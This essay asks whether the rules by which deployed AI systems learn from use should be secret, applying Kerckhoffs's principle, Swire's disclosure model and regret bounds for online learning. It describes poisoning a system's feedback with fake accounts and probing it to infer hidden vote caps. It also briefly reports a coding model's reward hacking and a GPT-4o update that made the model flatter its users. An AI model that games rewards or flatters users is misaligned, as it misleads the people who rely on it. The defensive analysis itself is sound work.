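# Should the Rules by Which AI Systems Learn from Deployment Be Kept Secret?

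## What are the rules by which a deployed AI system learns?

Many AI systems keep changing after their makers release them. A video site's recommendations shift with what people watch, a spam filter adjusts when users report a message, and a chat assistant may store something a person mentioned and bring it up months later. Each of these changes follows a learning rule, a procedure that somebody designed. The rule determines what the system collects from use, how that material counts as evidence, and when the result takes effect.

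People disagree about whether outsiders should know such rules. Cryptographers hold that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a key, which is a small secret that is easy to replace. People who fight spam and manipulation tend to prefer secrecy, because anyone who can read a rule can work out how to get around it. The stakes are higher when the system learns, because someone who understands the rule may be able to change what the system does for other people. People who don't understand the rule may also have no way to tell why the system's behavior changed.

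### How use changes a released system

According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a deployed system learns when it writes information from use back into its stored state or its parameters, so that earlier inputs affect later behaviour. A chatbot that answers questions about a long document but loses the document after the conversation has not learned in this sense. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The stored state belongs to the software around the model and includes memories, skills and other notes that the model can read. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks with tools), locates learning in the same two places.

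Changing the weights is the heavier method. The provider gathers feedback signals and trains the model further on them. These signals are ratings, clicks, kept edits and any other user actions that the rule counts as evidence of good or bad behaviour. Providers of large language models do this training in batches, every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of such models. Providers also use some usage data to train new models. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens (fragments of words) from developers' work with agents.

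User feedback can also affect a model indirectly. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk on Composer, Cursor's own coding model, which describes using feedback to shape tests and harder training tasks, on which the next model is then trained. Individual votes don't enter training directly this way, but they still influence the weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a faster loop that retrained Composer on users' responses as often as every five hours. Its results are for Composer 1.5, and the loop may have changed with version 2.5, which came out in May 2026.

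A provider can instead leave the weights alone and store notes about one user. ChatGPT has done this since April 2024. At first, users triggered most memory writes, the steps at which an assistant stores something for later conversations, by asking it to save a fact. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version that began to reach subscribers in June 2026. A background process builds a picture of the user from many past chats and revises it over time, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. As Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out, the system now selects what to store.

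With a shared store, one person's session can alter another person's results, again without any retraining. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps such a store for each code repository. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a reviewing agent that notices that three files must carry the same version number and records this. The next agent to edit one of those files, perhaps for a different developer, reads the note and updates all three. In GitHub's own trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it had none. GitHub announced the change to default use in March 2026, in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a wider process for companies, also called "dreaming". It runs on a schedule, reads the sessions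 of several agents, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the agents' memory accordingly. Anthropic released it in May 2026 as a research preview.

In late 2026, ordinary commercial products include both kinds of memory, and providers retrain periodically on usage, but near-continuous weight updates remain the exception. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a newsletter overview, attributes the order in which these methods arrived to trust. Memories and revised instructions require few resources, and people can inspect and undo them. Before a company lets weights change routinely, it needs to address privacy, the loss of old abilities, and poisoning, which means feeding a system material meant to make it learn something false or harmful. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends the same order.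 An assistant should remember a preference by the next day and reflect a new policy by the next week, while weight updates should be rarer and come with regression tests, which check that old abilities survive.

### Why let a released system learn at all?

A system that never changed after release would have no learning rule to hide. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that freezing a system is the wrong choice for many uses of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They criticize the habit of training a system, freezing it and retraining it only once it has visibly got worse.

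The argument assumes that the world the system works in is too complex for it to find a best way of behaving before release, and that some measure of success keeps arriving afterward. Under these conditions, a system that stops learning gets worse if its own actions change its surroundings (as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes), the surroundings change by themselves, the operator's goals change, or situations arise that training didn't cover. The best available system therefore never stops adjusting. Behdin and colleagues grant that the argument doesn't apply to some systems, such as a checkers program that has solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

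Their two commercial cases are Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release and data collection took one and a half to two hours. It ended up showing 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system, which began learning from the outcomes of its own matches in 2021, brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. The companies themselves produced these numbers, and both tasks are narrow, with success or failure quickly visible. The results are good evidence that learning after release can be commercially useful, but weaker evidence about a general assistant, whose users may not know for weeks whether its advice was any good.

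Behdin and colleagues also address the safety objection that an operator can test a frozen system exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. They answer that the catalogue goes out of date as the world changes, and that retraining by hand carries its own risks. This is a fair reply to the view that a frozen system stays safe, but it doesn't establish that a system that changes every two hours is safer. They therefore ask for live monitoring and a fallback version in case the learning system misbehaves.

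They state that their case covers only settings where the signal "exists and can be trusted", and this restriction is the important part for the question of secrecy. They count click-through rates and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, but on most products anybody with an account can click or accept, including people who want the system to learn something else.

### The parts of a learning rule

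Behdin and colleagues define a learning rule as a function σ from histories, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, to a probability distribution over the policies, or ways of behaving, that it could adopt next. This definition covers periodic retraining as well as constant updating, so a provider that retrains its system twice a year has a learning rule, even if people carry out half the steps by hand.

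The function σ stands for a good deal of engineering. For example, an assistant might be able to answer a certain kind of question with either of two replies and learn from thumbs-up votes which one to prefer. Its operator caps the number of votes each account may cast and ignores votes from new accounts. Before an update goes live, the operator tests it on a held-out set of questions, which have known good answers and are not used for learning. The learning rule in this example consists of seven decisions.

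| Part | What the operator decides | In the two-reply assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which events to record, and from whom | Thumbs-up votes on either reply |
| Scoring | What an event is evidence of | A vote favours the reply that received it |
| Weighting | How much each piece of evidence counts | No account counts for more than the cap |
| Filtering | What to throw away | Votes from new accounts |
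| Timing | When the evidence changes behaviour | In batches, on a schedule |
| Checks | What an update must pass before release | The held-out set |
| Rollback | How to undo an update | The operator keeps the previous version |

Real rules have the same parts, though not always in this order. GitHub publishes much of the rules by which Copilot learns. According to its documentation, Copilot records facts about a repository only in response to people who have permission to change its code. Each fact cites the lines of code that support it. Copilot checks those lines against the current code before relying on the fact, and deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days. Repository owners can also delete facts themselves. Copilot stores a fact when its language model judges that the fact will matter for later tasks. GitHub can publish the instruction it gives the model, but not the standard the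 model applies in making that judgement.

Checks and rollback vary more than the other parts. Lyft checked its new matching system partly in use, by alternating between it and the old one on live traffic. *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for its memory process, describes a cautious arrangement in which the process reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. A developer can read the new store and discard it, or let the changes through automatically without anyone reading them first. Checks also miss problems they weren't built to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had made it flatter its users.

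### The rule, the learned state and the data

People who ask a company to "open up the algorithm" may want any of several things, including the system's learning rule or its learned state. The difference is easier to see in a tiny neural network, with 64 adjustable numbers, that Behdin and colleagues use as an illustration. The learning rule is the method for changing those numbers, such as stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces error. The learned state is their current values. These values keep changing under the same rule unless the adjustments shrink to zero, at which point the network settles on one state and learning ends. The same rule would produce different values if the network had learned from a different history.

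In the two-reply assistant, the rule is the table above, the learned state is the current preference for one reply, and the raw data is the log of who voted for what. An operator could publish the rule without revealing anyone's vote. Even if the operator kept the rule secret, anyone could learn much of the learned state by asking the assistant a question and seeing which reply it gives.

Some of what a deployed system learns is easy to read. Copilot's memories are sentences with references, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories that developers can export as files, with logs for auditing. But when learning is stored in a model's weights, even a person with full access to all of them can't tell what last week's feedback taught the model. Disclosure wouldn't help, because researchers don't yet know how to interpret weights that well. A company could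 publish its entire learning rule and still be unable to explain what an update had done.

The boundary between rule and state may not last. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a language model adjusts its own weights. They tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. The hard part is finding which of 27 billion parameters to change. If the model makes that choice, part of the learning rule is in the weights and is as hard to read as they are. This is laboratory work, but in deployed systems it would limit what publishing a rule could achieve.

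### Hidden from whom?

People want to know an operator's secret rule for different reasons. An attacker who hopes to make the two-reply assistant favour the worse reply would want to know the vote cap and how old an account must be before its votes count, to work out how many accounts to prepare and how long to leave them idle. Ordinary users have little use for either number and are more likely to ask whether their votes affect anyone else, or whether a private remark will resurface in a later chat.

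Competitors could copy a good recipe, so the operator has a commercial reason for secrecy in addition to preventing attacks. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason is motivating the operator. Auditors need more information than anyone else on the list, because they need the exact figure and the logs to check that the operator really applies the cap, but they can also sign a confidentiality agreement. The general public includes researchers who might spot a flaw that the operator missed, and people who never use the assistant but are affected by it.

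The model itself is a less obvious audience for the rule. Training exposes the model to the rule even if no one describes it, because behavior that earns a higher score becomes more frequent. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer engaged in reward hacking, which is raising a training score in ways the designers did not intend. Withholding documents about training from a model guards against a different risk, that the model will act on what it reads in them.

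Whether to keep the rule secret is therefore a separate question for each part of it and each audience, and the answers constrain one another. An operator can brief an auditor without telling the public, but it can hardly brief its users without telling attackers, who can open accounts like anyone else. Giving different audiences different amounts of detail is called tiered disclosure, and GitHub already practises a form of it for what Copilot has learned. Anyone can read that unused memories expire after 28 days. A repository's owners can review and delete the stored facts about it, and a user's personal preferences are open to that user and, on business plans, to an administrator.

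## What does Kerckhoffs's principle ask for, and does a learning rule have a key?

Cryptographers have faced a version of this problem since the nineteenth century. An army has to tell its officers how its cipher works, and the enemy eventually finds out too. Cryptographers responded by making a cipher's security depend only on keeping a key secret. An operator could treat its learning rule the same way if some part of the rule could serve as a key.

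### What the principle requires

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that many commanders would share indefinitely. The requirement now called Kerckhoffs's principle is that the cipher must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that officers can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. The other four are that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, suit the telegraph, need only one person to carry and operate it, and be easy to use.

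Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of tables, dictionaries and machines. The French army of the time relied on a code dictionary, and if many officers carried copies, the army could lose the whole system in any battle that one of them fought. It could therefore give the dictionary only to its most senior commanders, although junior officers also needed to send secret messages.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave the idea a mathematical form. It defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, … Tₘ, each of which turns a message into a cryptogram, together with the probability of choosing each one. The key is the number i that identifies the chosen transformation. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the family and the probabilities, but not i. Shannon considers this assumption safe because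 it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect others to discover the system eventually.

According to Shannon, a codebreaker who doesn't know the type of cipher can treat the type as part of the key. If the cipher could be any of three types, hiding the type adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty, which is less than two more random bits in the key would add.

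Neither Kerckhoffs's requirement nor Shannon's assumption requires anyone to publish the method. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) asks designers only to treat the design as public knowledge, and he notes on a website about the original article that the method need not be public. Kerckhoffs recommended publication separately, urging the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a cipher that military schools could teach openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it. An operator can therefore keep its learning rule confidential and still follow the principle, provided the system would remain safe if a former employee posted the rule online.

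### Reasons for putting the secrecy in a key

Designs leak because many people have to know them. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this point about computers in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017), partly reproduce. They thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. The argument is somewhat weaker for a learning rule, which usually stays on the operator's own servers instead of shipping to customers. But engineers who know the rule still change jobs, and users still see what it produces.

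When a secret leaks, the owner has to replace it. An army can agree on a new key far more quickly than it can design a new cipher and retrain its officers. Petitcolas says more generally that every secret in a security system is a potential source of breakage, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote the principle often forget the part about replacing keys. Kerckhoffs himself called the freedom to change keys essential but deceptive, because an army could not count on using it during a long campaign.

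A small secret is also easier to guard. An officer can memorize a key, but he has to carry a code dictionary with him. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords because these are "more easily protected" than a whole mechanism.

The last reason is that outsiders find flaws that designers miss. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that if the design isn't secret, many people can review it without weakening the system, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. Kerckhoffs describes what happened in one case without such checks. During the Russo-Turkish war, an encrypted dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official who handled ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to decipher it without the key, and the officer succeeded in a few hours.

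Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argue that hiding flaws makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. Their example is a weakness in the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. Security professionals held back what they knew, attackers learned of the problem long before most defenders did, and the delay probably set back the development of cryptographic protection for the system. Bellovin and Bush still accept giving the maker of a flawed product a short private warning.

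Some evidence supports limiting disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of their potential targets and were more likely to begin early. Openness therefore has a downside, which affects defenders first. This doesn't refute Bellovin and Bush, who accept a delay before publication and are mainly concerned with whether anyone repairs the flaw at all.

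### Obscurity as an extra layer

Few defenders of secret designs want to rely on secrecy alone. Saltzer and Schroeder report that people used to military security generally accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. Some of them would have kept the design secret anyway, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and especially increases the risk of getting caught.

*Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes Steven Bellovin, who opposes obscurity but takes a similar view. A former official of the US National Security Agency had told him that staff at its computer security centre routinely assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. Bellovin says that once a device has been designed on that assumption, there is nothing wrong with trying to keep it secret. The British codebreakers who attacked Germany's Enigma machine lost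 time because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors, even though that wiring was not part of the key.

How long an extra layer delays an attack depends on the attacker. Wilkins, in *Obscurity is the only security*, favours such layers but gives an example of one that achieves very little. An administrator moves a server's remote login service from its usual port (a numbered entry point) to a random one, so an attacker must send about 32,000 extra probes on average to find it. But an attacker who can scan one port across the whole internet in ten minutes can scan every port on some 65,000 machines in the same time. Wilkins sees more promise in tripwires, such as an alarm triggered by a command that the real staff know never to use.

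Wilkins also compares hidden layers to the pins of a lock. A skilled lockpicker sets the pins one at a time and never has to guess the whole combination. The two-reply assistant from the previous section has the same weakness. Suppose its minimum account age could be any of 30 values and its vote cap any of 10. An attacker can find the minimum age by casting single votes from accounts of different ages, then use old accounts to find the cap. This takes at most 40 trials, compared with up to 300 for testing every combination. Each trial also gives the operator a chance to notice something odd, which may be the better reason for hiding the numbers.

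### When does hiding help?

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) compared the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships", and tried to work out when each is right. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers assume that it helps defenders a lot and attackers hardly at all, while armies assume that it helps attackers a lot and defenders hardly at all. When disclosure helps both, defenders have to weigh the two effects before sharing what they know. When it helps neither, the information might as well be public.

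Swire then explains why openness is so often the better choice in computer security. A hidden defence works best against a first attack, and it loses value when attackers can easily try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Hackers can attack firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms this way, but soldiers who walk into a concealed trap may not get a second attempt.

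Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, observes that Swire's model has no numbers and only ranks its factors as high or low, including L, how much an attacker learns from each attack. Replying on Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate, and that there is less reason to withhold information if hackers can manage with merely adequate information and keep trying until something works. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire treats disclosure as all or nothing, when its supporters never proposed to disclose everything.

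We can use the model to compare learning rules even without numbers. If the two-reply assistant learns in monthly batches, an attacker sees the effect of a trial twelve times a year, mixed with the effects of everyone else's votes. If it learns every few hours, the attacker sees effects hundreds of times, and a secret rule will not stay secret for as long. Memory writes are even more exposed, because an attacker can open an account and check within minutes what the assistant has stored.

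Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that under ideal conditions secrecy makes no difference to security in the long run. He starts from the finding that after t hours of testing and repair, a large program still fails at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that hiding the code makes flaws λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing then remove only as many flaws as t/λ hours would with open code, so anyone who could read the code would meet failures at the higher rate of λK/t. Attackers can't read the code, so they find flaws λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

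Secrecy does help if the defenders can read the code and the attackers can't, because the rate then falls to K/(λt). Anderson expects this advantage to disappear quickly in commercial software, where tens of thousands of outside testers do more testing than a few dozen insiders. That reply is less convincing for a learning rule. Pre-release testers know they are testing a program and report its crashes, but few users of an assistant know that they are exercising its learning rule, and most couldn't recognise a failure in it. The operator's own engineers may therefore remain the main defenders.

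According to Anderson, the result requires that there are many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Real systems often violate these conditions, sometimes badly. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with specialised processors that few people outside the payments industry had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The earlier lack of known attacks had been little evidence of the processors' strength.

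The condition about fixing flaws causes the most trouble for learning rules. Publishing a cap of five votes per account helps an attacker, who can then cast exactly five from each, but it gives engineers nothing to repair because the cap is not a flaw. But if the operator forgot to apply the cap to votes cast through the mobile app, a reader of the rule might spot the gap and report it. Anderson's symmetry is therefore plausible for mistakes in a rule, but not for settings that work as intended and are useful for an attacker to know.

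### Four tests for a key

These arguments yield four tests for anything an operator wants to use as a key. It should be small, so that few people need to hold it. The operator should be able to replace it quickly after a leak. It should be hard for outsiders to infer from what the system does. And keeping it secret should be enough to keep the system safe, even when attackers know everything else. A setting that passes the first three tests but fails the fourth may still be worth hiding, but only as an extra layer of protection. The table applies the tests to five parts of a learning rule.

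| Candidate | Small? | Replaceable? | Hard to infer? | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Yes | Yes, at every update | Yes, if the generator is sound | Against some attacks |
| Held-out test set | Fairly | Slowly | Mostly | No |
| Identity of trusted raters | Yes | Slowly | Partly | Nearly, if only their votes count |
| Vote caps and thresholds | Yes | Yes, within a narrow range | No | No |
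| Scoring formula | No | Slowly | No | No |

Random draws come closest to a cryptographic key. Suppose the operator of the two-reply assistant counts only the votes from a few hours each week, and picks the hours at random after the week is over. An attacker who can flood the system for one hour, but not all week, gains little from knowing the rest of the rule. Past draws don't help predict the next one. For some learning problems, hidden randomness provably protects a public algorithm, as the next section explains. But random draws don't stop an attacker who casts 60% of the votes in every hour, because that attacker will have about 60% of the votes in whichever hours the operator picks.

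The held-out test set is a weaker candidate. It may contain thousands of questions, and to replace it, people must write new ones and check the answers. Outsiders learn little about it directly, since they see at most whether each update passed, though a system that updates every five hours produces about 1,750 such results a year. The larger danger may come from inside, because engineers who keep adjusting an update until it passes gradually fit the system to the test set. Even a perfectly secret set catches only the damage that its questions cover, so an attacker who changes the system's answer to one obscure question will probably go undetected.

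If the operator counts only the votes of 200 raters it trusts, fake accounts have no effect, however much their owner knows about the rule. Much of this protection would remain if the operator published the names, because an attacker would still need the raters' passwords or cooperation. Hiding the names mainly protects the raters from bribery and pressure. The list does leak, since raters talk and a patient observer may notice whose votes precede a change. Replacing the raters takes time, because the operator has to establish that the new ones are trustworthy. Another drawback is that the system stops learning from everyone else.

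A vote cap makes a poor key under Shannon's definition. A good key is one of an enormous number of possibilities, but a useful cap might be any of ten or so values, because a very high cap does nothing and a cap of zero stops the learning. An attacker may not even need to find the cap. To place 1,000 votes under a hidden cap of five, an attacker who doesn't know the cap can cast one vote from each of 1,000 accounts, while one who knows it needs only 200 accounts. Secrecy therefore multiplies the number of accounts needed by at most five, which may be worthwhile if accounts are expensive but isn't if they are nearly free.

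The scoring formula corresponds to Kerckhoffs's code dictionary. Many engineers work on it, changing it means testing or retraining the system, and every reply the assistant gives is evidence about it. An operator may still want to keep it from competitors. Swire treated that motive separately in a later paper, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A regulator has reason to do the same, because a company can have a valid trade secret in a formula whose secrecy does little for security.

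### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

Shannon proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret, meaning that an enemy who intercepts a cryptogram learns nothing new about the message. This requires a key at least as long as the messages it protects. Everyday ciphers use much shorter keys and have no such guarantee. They rely on mathematical problems that people have failed to solve efficiently, or on public designs that have survived years of attack, but their designers can at least estimate how much computation the known attacks would take. The operator of a learning system usually has no comparable estimate. The cost of shifting an assistant's preference depends on the price of accounts and the number of honest votes, and either can change within a week.

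Learning systems also reveal information about their rules each time they respond. Ciphertext similarly reveals information about its key, and Shannon estimated how much of it an enemy needs to determine the key. For common ciphers, the amount is roughly H(K)/D, where H(K) measures the size of the key space and D is the redundancy of the language, or how predictable its letters are. Shannon put the figure at about 30 letters for a cipher that replaces each letter of English with another. Many keys usually remain plausible with 15 letters of text, but usually only one does with 50.

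The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long a vote cap can stay secret. Ten equally likely values amount to 3.3 bits of uncertainty. If each trial is noisy and yields only a tenth of a bit, an attacker needs at least 33 trials on average. A cipher designer could lengthen the key to require more trials, but the operator has only so many sensible values for a cap. The operator can instead change the cap before attackers can complete their trials, or make each trial less informative by updating slowly and adding randomness. People have already reverse-engineered spam filters by this kind of probing.

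A more basic difference is who holds the key. A cipher protects a message because the intended reader has the key and the enemy doesn't. With votes, an honest user who picks the better reply has no secret that an attacker with an account lacks. Trusted raters are an exception because their passwords set them apart, but an operator that wants to learn from the general public has to accept votes from strangers. It can keep secret how it samples those votes, but it still won't know which strangers are honest.

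## Can a system that keeps learning stay safe when its rule is public?

Random draws came closer than any other part of a learning rule to passing the tests for a key. Learning theorists have worked out how much protection these draws give by studying a game in which an opponent knows the learner's whole algorithm and supplies the worst data it can find. In the basic game, a public algorithm with hidden draws does almost as well as if it had known the best option from the start. But in a related game, where the learner makes decisions about people who want a favourable one, hiding the draws makes the learner do worse.

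### The online learning game

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the game in rounds. In each round, an adversary gives every option a loss, here between 0 and 1. The learner picks an option without seeing the losses, suffers that option's loss, and then sees the losses of all the options. For the two-reply assistant, a round is one user's question, the options are replies A and B, and a loss of 1 means the reply would have failed that user.

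Regret is how much more the learner loses than the best fixed choice would have lost over the same period. If ℓₜ(i) is the loss of option i in round t, and iₜ is the option the learner picks, then the regret after T rounds is

R = Σₜ ℓₜ(iₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i).

If the assistant fails 3,000 users, and always giving reply A would have failed 2,900, its regret is 100. Low regret means that the adversary couldn't keep the learner away from the better reply for long. The assistant may still fail many users, because both replies may be poor.

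A learner that makes no random choices can't keep its regret low once its algorithm is public. An adversary can run a copy of the algorithm, see which of two replies the learner will give next, and assign that reply a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has lost 10,000. The two replies' losses also add up to 10,000, so always giving the better reply would have lost at most 5,000, and the learner's regret is at least 5,000.

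Sensible rules fail this way too. Suppose the assistant follows the leader, meaning it always gives whichever of replies A and B has the smaller total loss so far. The adversary first gives A a loss of one half and B none. B is now ahead, so the assistant picks B, and the adversary gives B a loss of 1. That puts A ahead, so A gets the next loss. If the adversary keeps alternating, the assistant's choice fails every round, although each reply fails only about half the time. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) uses an alternating sequence of this kind to show why following the leader fails. Keeping the code secret would help little, since an attacker only has to guess that the assistant follows the leader.

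### Hedge

The standard remedy is an algorithm called Hedge, which Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out in a few lines:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each option's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss in that round and η, the learning rate, is a small fixed number.
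4. Go back to step 2.

For N options and T rounds, a good learning rate is η = √((8 ln N)/T). With two replies and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.024, so each loss reduces a reply's weight by a little over 2%. Once A has lost 30 more rounds than B, it has about half of B's weight, and the assistant gives reply A a third of the time. Once A has lost 100 more rounds than B, the assistant gives it about 9% of the time.

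Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the expected regret of Hedge over T rounds with N replies is then at most √((T ln N)/2), whatever the adversary does. For two replies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59, whereas every deterministic learner can have a regret of 5,000 in the same game. Actual regret can be higher by chance, but it stays below about 211 with 99% probability. The bound on expected regret grows slowly as replies are added, reaching only about 186 with 1,000 replies.

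The proof follows the total weight of all the options, which starts at N. If the best option's total loss is L*, its own final weight is e^(−ηL*), and the total can't be smaller than that. But the total shrinks whenever the learner does badly, because the learner expects a large loss only when much of the weight is on losing options. In each round the logarithm of the total falls by at least η times the learner's expected loss, minus η²/8. A learner that lost much more than L* would have driven the total below the weight of the best option, which is impossible. Combining the two limits gives a bound on expected regret of

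(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term comes from starting without knowing which option is best, and the second comes from reacting to every loss. The learning rate above makes them equal, at about 29 each.

Publication also lets an attacker work out the best strategy against Hedge. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) describes such a strategy. For most of the game the attacker alternates between the options, so that neither gets ahead, and then favours a single option until the end. The learner loses a little at each alternation, because it gives more weight to the option that has just done well, and loses more at the end while it shifts weight to the favoured option. In a long game with two options, this attack produces a regret of about √((T ln N)/2), which is no more than the bound already allowed.

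The adversary can know the steps of Hedge, the learning rate and every past draw, and can calculate the current weights from them. Only the next draw must stay secret, and the learner can reveal it as soon as it has acted. But if the adversary can predict the random number generator, it is facing a deterministic learner again and can bring the learner's regret back to 5,000.

Hedge requires feedback on both replies, but most products collect votes only on the reply the user saw. Slivkins explains that algorithms for that case use Hedge as a component. They have higher regret because they must sometimes try an option just to measure how well it is doing.

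### When hiding the draw makes things worse

The bound on Hedge is based on comparing the learner with the recorded losses. Slivkins warns that this comparison can mislead when the learner's choices change how people behave. For example, if the assistant can give one of two replies, whichever one it hasn't been giving may look better in the record. The operator could then calculate the regret correctly and still not know which reply the assistant should give.

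Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study a game in which people adapt to a rule to be accepted. For example, a lender decides which applicants get a loan, and applicants may open credit cards to look more creditworthy. An adversary picks each applicant, who then changes whatever they can to be approved. Ahmadi and colleagues compare the lender with the best fixed rule, accounting for how the same applicants would have adapted to that rule.

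Their main example can be restated with certificates. A lender has ten candidate rules, each of which accepts a different certificate and nothing else. A qualified applicant can get any one of the ten, but an unqualified applicant holds one certificate and can't get another. If the lender picks a rule at random and hides its choice, qualified applicants have to guess which certificate to get, and nine out of ten guess wrong. If the lender announces the choice first, they all get the right certificate, while an unqualified applicant still has only a one in ten chance of holding it.

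The lender can't fix the hidden version by choosing better probabilities. If some certificate, or having none, gives at least a 50% chance of acceptance, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant who can get that chance. If no option does, it sends a qualified applicant, whom the lender will probably reject. The lender therefore makes at least 5,000 mistakes on average over 10,000 applicants. At most one of the ten rules is wrong about any applicant, so the best rule makes at most 1,000 mistakes. The lender's regret grows in proportion to the number of applicants, as it did for the deterministic learner in the first game.

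For announced draws, Ahmadi and colleagues found algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of applicants. One of them accepts everybody at randomly chosen moments, so applicants have no reason to change anything and the lender sees them as they are. It then uses Hedge to choose among the rules. With ten rules and 10,000 applicants, it would accept about 610 this way. A real lender would probably find that too expensive, but the algorithm shows that regret can grow this slowly when draws are announced, which is impossible when they are hidden.

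The two games differ in who responds to the draw. In the basic game, the only other player is an opponent who gains whatever the learner loses, so the learner should tell that player nothing about the next draw. The lending game has an adversary and also applicants, many of whom want the same outcome as the lender. The lender hides the draw from the adversary until the adversary has picked the next applicant, then tells the applicant. This makes the applicant's response predictable and, if the applicant is qualified, useful. Someone who floods the two-reply assistant with false votes plays the role of the opponent in the basic game, while a legitimate shop that edits its emails to get past a spam filter is closer to an applicant in the lending game.

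An operator might compromise by publishing old rules and hiding the current one. Universities do something similar when they publish last year's admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that applicants then respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. Compared with publishing the current rule, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. In other cases it grows with the number of different applicants who could make themselves look alike. Applicants who aim at an outdated rule still change their applications, but the university can no longer tell what the original applications looked like.

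This result refutes the assumption that hiding a rule can't do harm. It covers only worst cases for learners that make no random choices, so it doesn't show that every admissions office should publish its current cutoff. Economic models of gaming address the separate question of whether the people who adapt are improving or cheating.

### Limiting the influence of each account

Low regret is useful only to the extent that the losses are trustworthy. If hostile accounts supply most of the votes, Hedge will quickly and reliably learn to favor whatever those accounts vote for. The operator therefore also has to limit how much any one account can contribute.

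Suppose 1,000 honest accounts each cast one vote on the two replies, 600 for A and 400 for B, and the assistant gives the reply with more votes. Without a cap, twenty hostile accounts casting 100 votes each for B would make B win by 2,400 to 600. With a cap of one vote per account, A would still win by 600 to 420. The number of hostile accounts needed to make B win depends on the cap.

| Votes allowed per account | Hostile accounts needed |
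|---|---|
| 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 41 |
| 1 | 201 |

An attacker who knows that the cap is one still needs 201 accounts. Hiding a higher cap may make an attacker prepare more accounts than necessary, but the operator could make every attacker need 201 by setting the cap at one. The drawback of the stricter cap is that an honest person who uses the assistant every day has no more say than someone who tried it once.

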